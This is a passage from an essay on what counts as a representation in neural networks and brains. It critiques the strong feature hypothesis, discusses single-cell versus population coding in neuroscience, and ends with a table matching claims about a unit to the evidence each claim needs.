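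Williams and colleagues oppose a view close to what interpretability researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that the basic parts of a network's computation are directions with one meaning each, so a complete list of them would in principle explain everything the network does. There is plenty of support for a weaker hypothesis, that networks carry some information along directions, but the strong one has three problems.

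The view that directions are the right thing to interpret seems to predict a fixed set of directions on which large, well-trained sparse autoencoders should agree, and so far they don't. It may also assume the understanding it is meant to explain. If a network recognises faces because its face direction is active, we still have to explain why that direction represents faces, and the answer presumably depends on how the rest of the network uses it. This is Dennett's worry about interpreters in the head, applied to directions instead of cells.

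The third problem is that a system's behaviour can follow a pattern that no state of the system represents. In Dennett's example, the designer of a chess program criticises a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps predict the rival program's play, but no line of that program contains such a rule. The tendency comes from many other things the program does. An image network might likewise favour faces near the centre of a picture without representing that preference. A search for a "central face" direction would then find nothing, or find something that doesn't affect the behaviour.

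### Single cells and populations

Neuroscientists also have to choose what to treat as the vehicle of representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan argue that the debate about evidence for neural representation has gone wrong because it assumes that single neurons encode information in their spiking.

Burnston makes the case more fully in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, where he criticises the idea that each step of a computation has its own content, carried by a distinct part of the brain. Many cells have mixed selectivity, meaning that several features of a task each help to explain their firing. Such cells are common in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, and researchers have also found them in perceptual areas.

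In a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, monkeys saw coloured moving dots and had to report either their movement or their colour, depending on a cue. Most cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of movement, colour, cue and coming choice, so sorting them into movement cells and colour cells would have failed. But the researchers could separate these influences by using weighted combinations of many cells. They also found that information about the irrelevant property reached the area but had little effect on the choice. A weighted combination of cells, like a single cell, can therefore carry information that the animal isn't using at the time.

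Burnston concludes that the vehicles of representation are patterns across the whole population, and that we can tell them apart by how each task feature changes the path of the population's activity over time. He remains a realist about vehicles because these paths are real physical processes, even if none of them belongs to a single cell.

Ryan's research on memory gives a reason to look beyond the firing of cells. In 2015 he and his colleagues gave mice a drug just after they had learned to fear a certain place, and the mice later showed little sign of remembering it. When the researchers used light to activate cells that had been active during the learning, the mice froze in fear. The memory had apparently survived in the pattern of connections between cells, although the place no longer brought it back. Researchers who only recorded the mice's normal brain activity could easily have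 missed it.

These arguments are reasons not to assume that single cells are the vehicles everywhere, but single cells may still be the vehicles in some places. An edge cell's selectivity is much easier to describe than a prefrontal cell's, and currents applied to small clusters of cells in MT changed monkeys' judgements in the predicted direction. The face cells that each follow an axis are an intermediate case, because one cell's firing is easy to predict but only a group can identify a face. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, point out that nobody yet knows whether the activity of single neurons, dynamical processes or properties of networks will explain cognition. The vehicle may well differ between areas and tasks.

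### Whether directions can stand in for things

Interpreting directions instead of units does not settle whether anything stands in for a face. Suppose engineers rewire the reflex camera so that its motor responds to a weighted sum of forty units instead of the face unit. The sum might track faces better than any one unit, and silencing it might do more damage. The camera would still tilt by ten degrees whenever the sum was high, so the direction would be a relay, as the unit was. A direction in one layer can also become a unit in the next, as the sum for B does in the three-feature example, and it would be strange if that step turned a relay into a representation.

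Likewise, the case for calling the memory camera's stored value a stand-in for a person would be the same whether the value was in one unit or spread over a thousand.

Researchers have good reason to look beyond single units, because testing the wrong structure may give the wrong answer. If forty units together carry a network's information about faces, silencing one might have no effect and wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use that information. Larger structures also allow a test that a single unit doesn't. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within their activity, so a model could work out which day comes two days after Monday by moving two steps around the circle. When the researchers altered the activity within the circle, the models' answers to such questions changed accordingly. This is evidence that the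 models use relations among the states, which strict definitions of structural representation require and a single detector can't provide.

The wording of a claim about a unit or a direction should match the tests that support it. Pohl and colleagues' criteria cover only the first three rows of the table below. Sensitivity, specificity and invariance belong to the first two rows, and function belongs to the third. A claim about a direction needs two more checks than a claim about a unit, because the researcher has chosen the direction from a vast number of possible ones. Repeating the search should find the direction again, and altering it should have more effect than altering a random direction by the same amount.

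| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording it licenses for the face unit |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to | Tests that vary one property while holding others fixed, and that include weak responses as well as the strongest | "The unit's output rises by about 6 for a pale oval with two dark spots, and by about 1 more if the oval belongs to a face." |
| Carries information about | A measured dependence between the output and the feature, in a stated collection of pictures | "Where one photograph in ten shows a face, the unit's firing carries about 0.27 bits about whether a face is present." |
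| Is used for | Silencing, stimulating or replacing the activity, with results for each category and a comparison with other units | "The network uses the unit in labelling faces: silencing it cuts correct labels from 80 to 50 of 100 faces, and from 720 to 718 of 900 other photographs." This holds only if silencing similar units does not do the same. |
| Stands in for | Evidence that the system uses the activity to deal with something absent, or relies on relations among such states, and tests that separate the proposed content from its rivals | For the network that only labels photographs, none. For the rebuilt memory camera, if it passes the tests with the door and the footsteps: "The camera uses the unit's lasting activity as a stand-in for a person who is out of view." |
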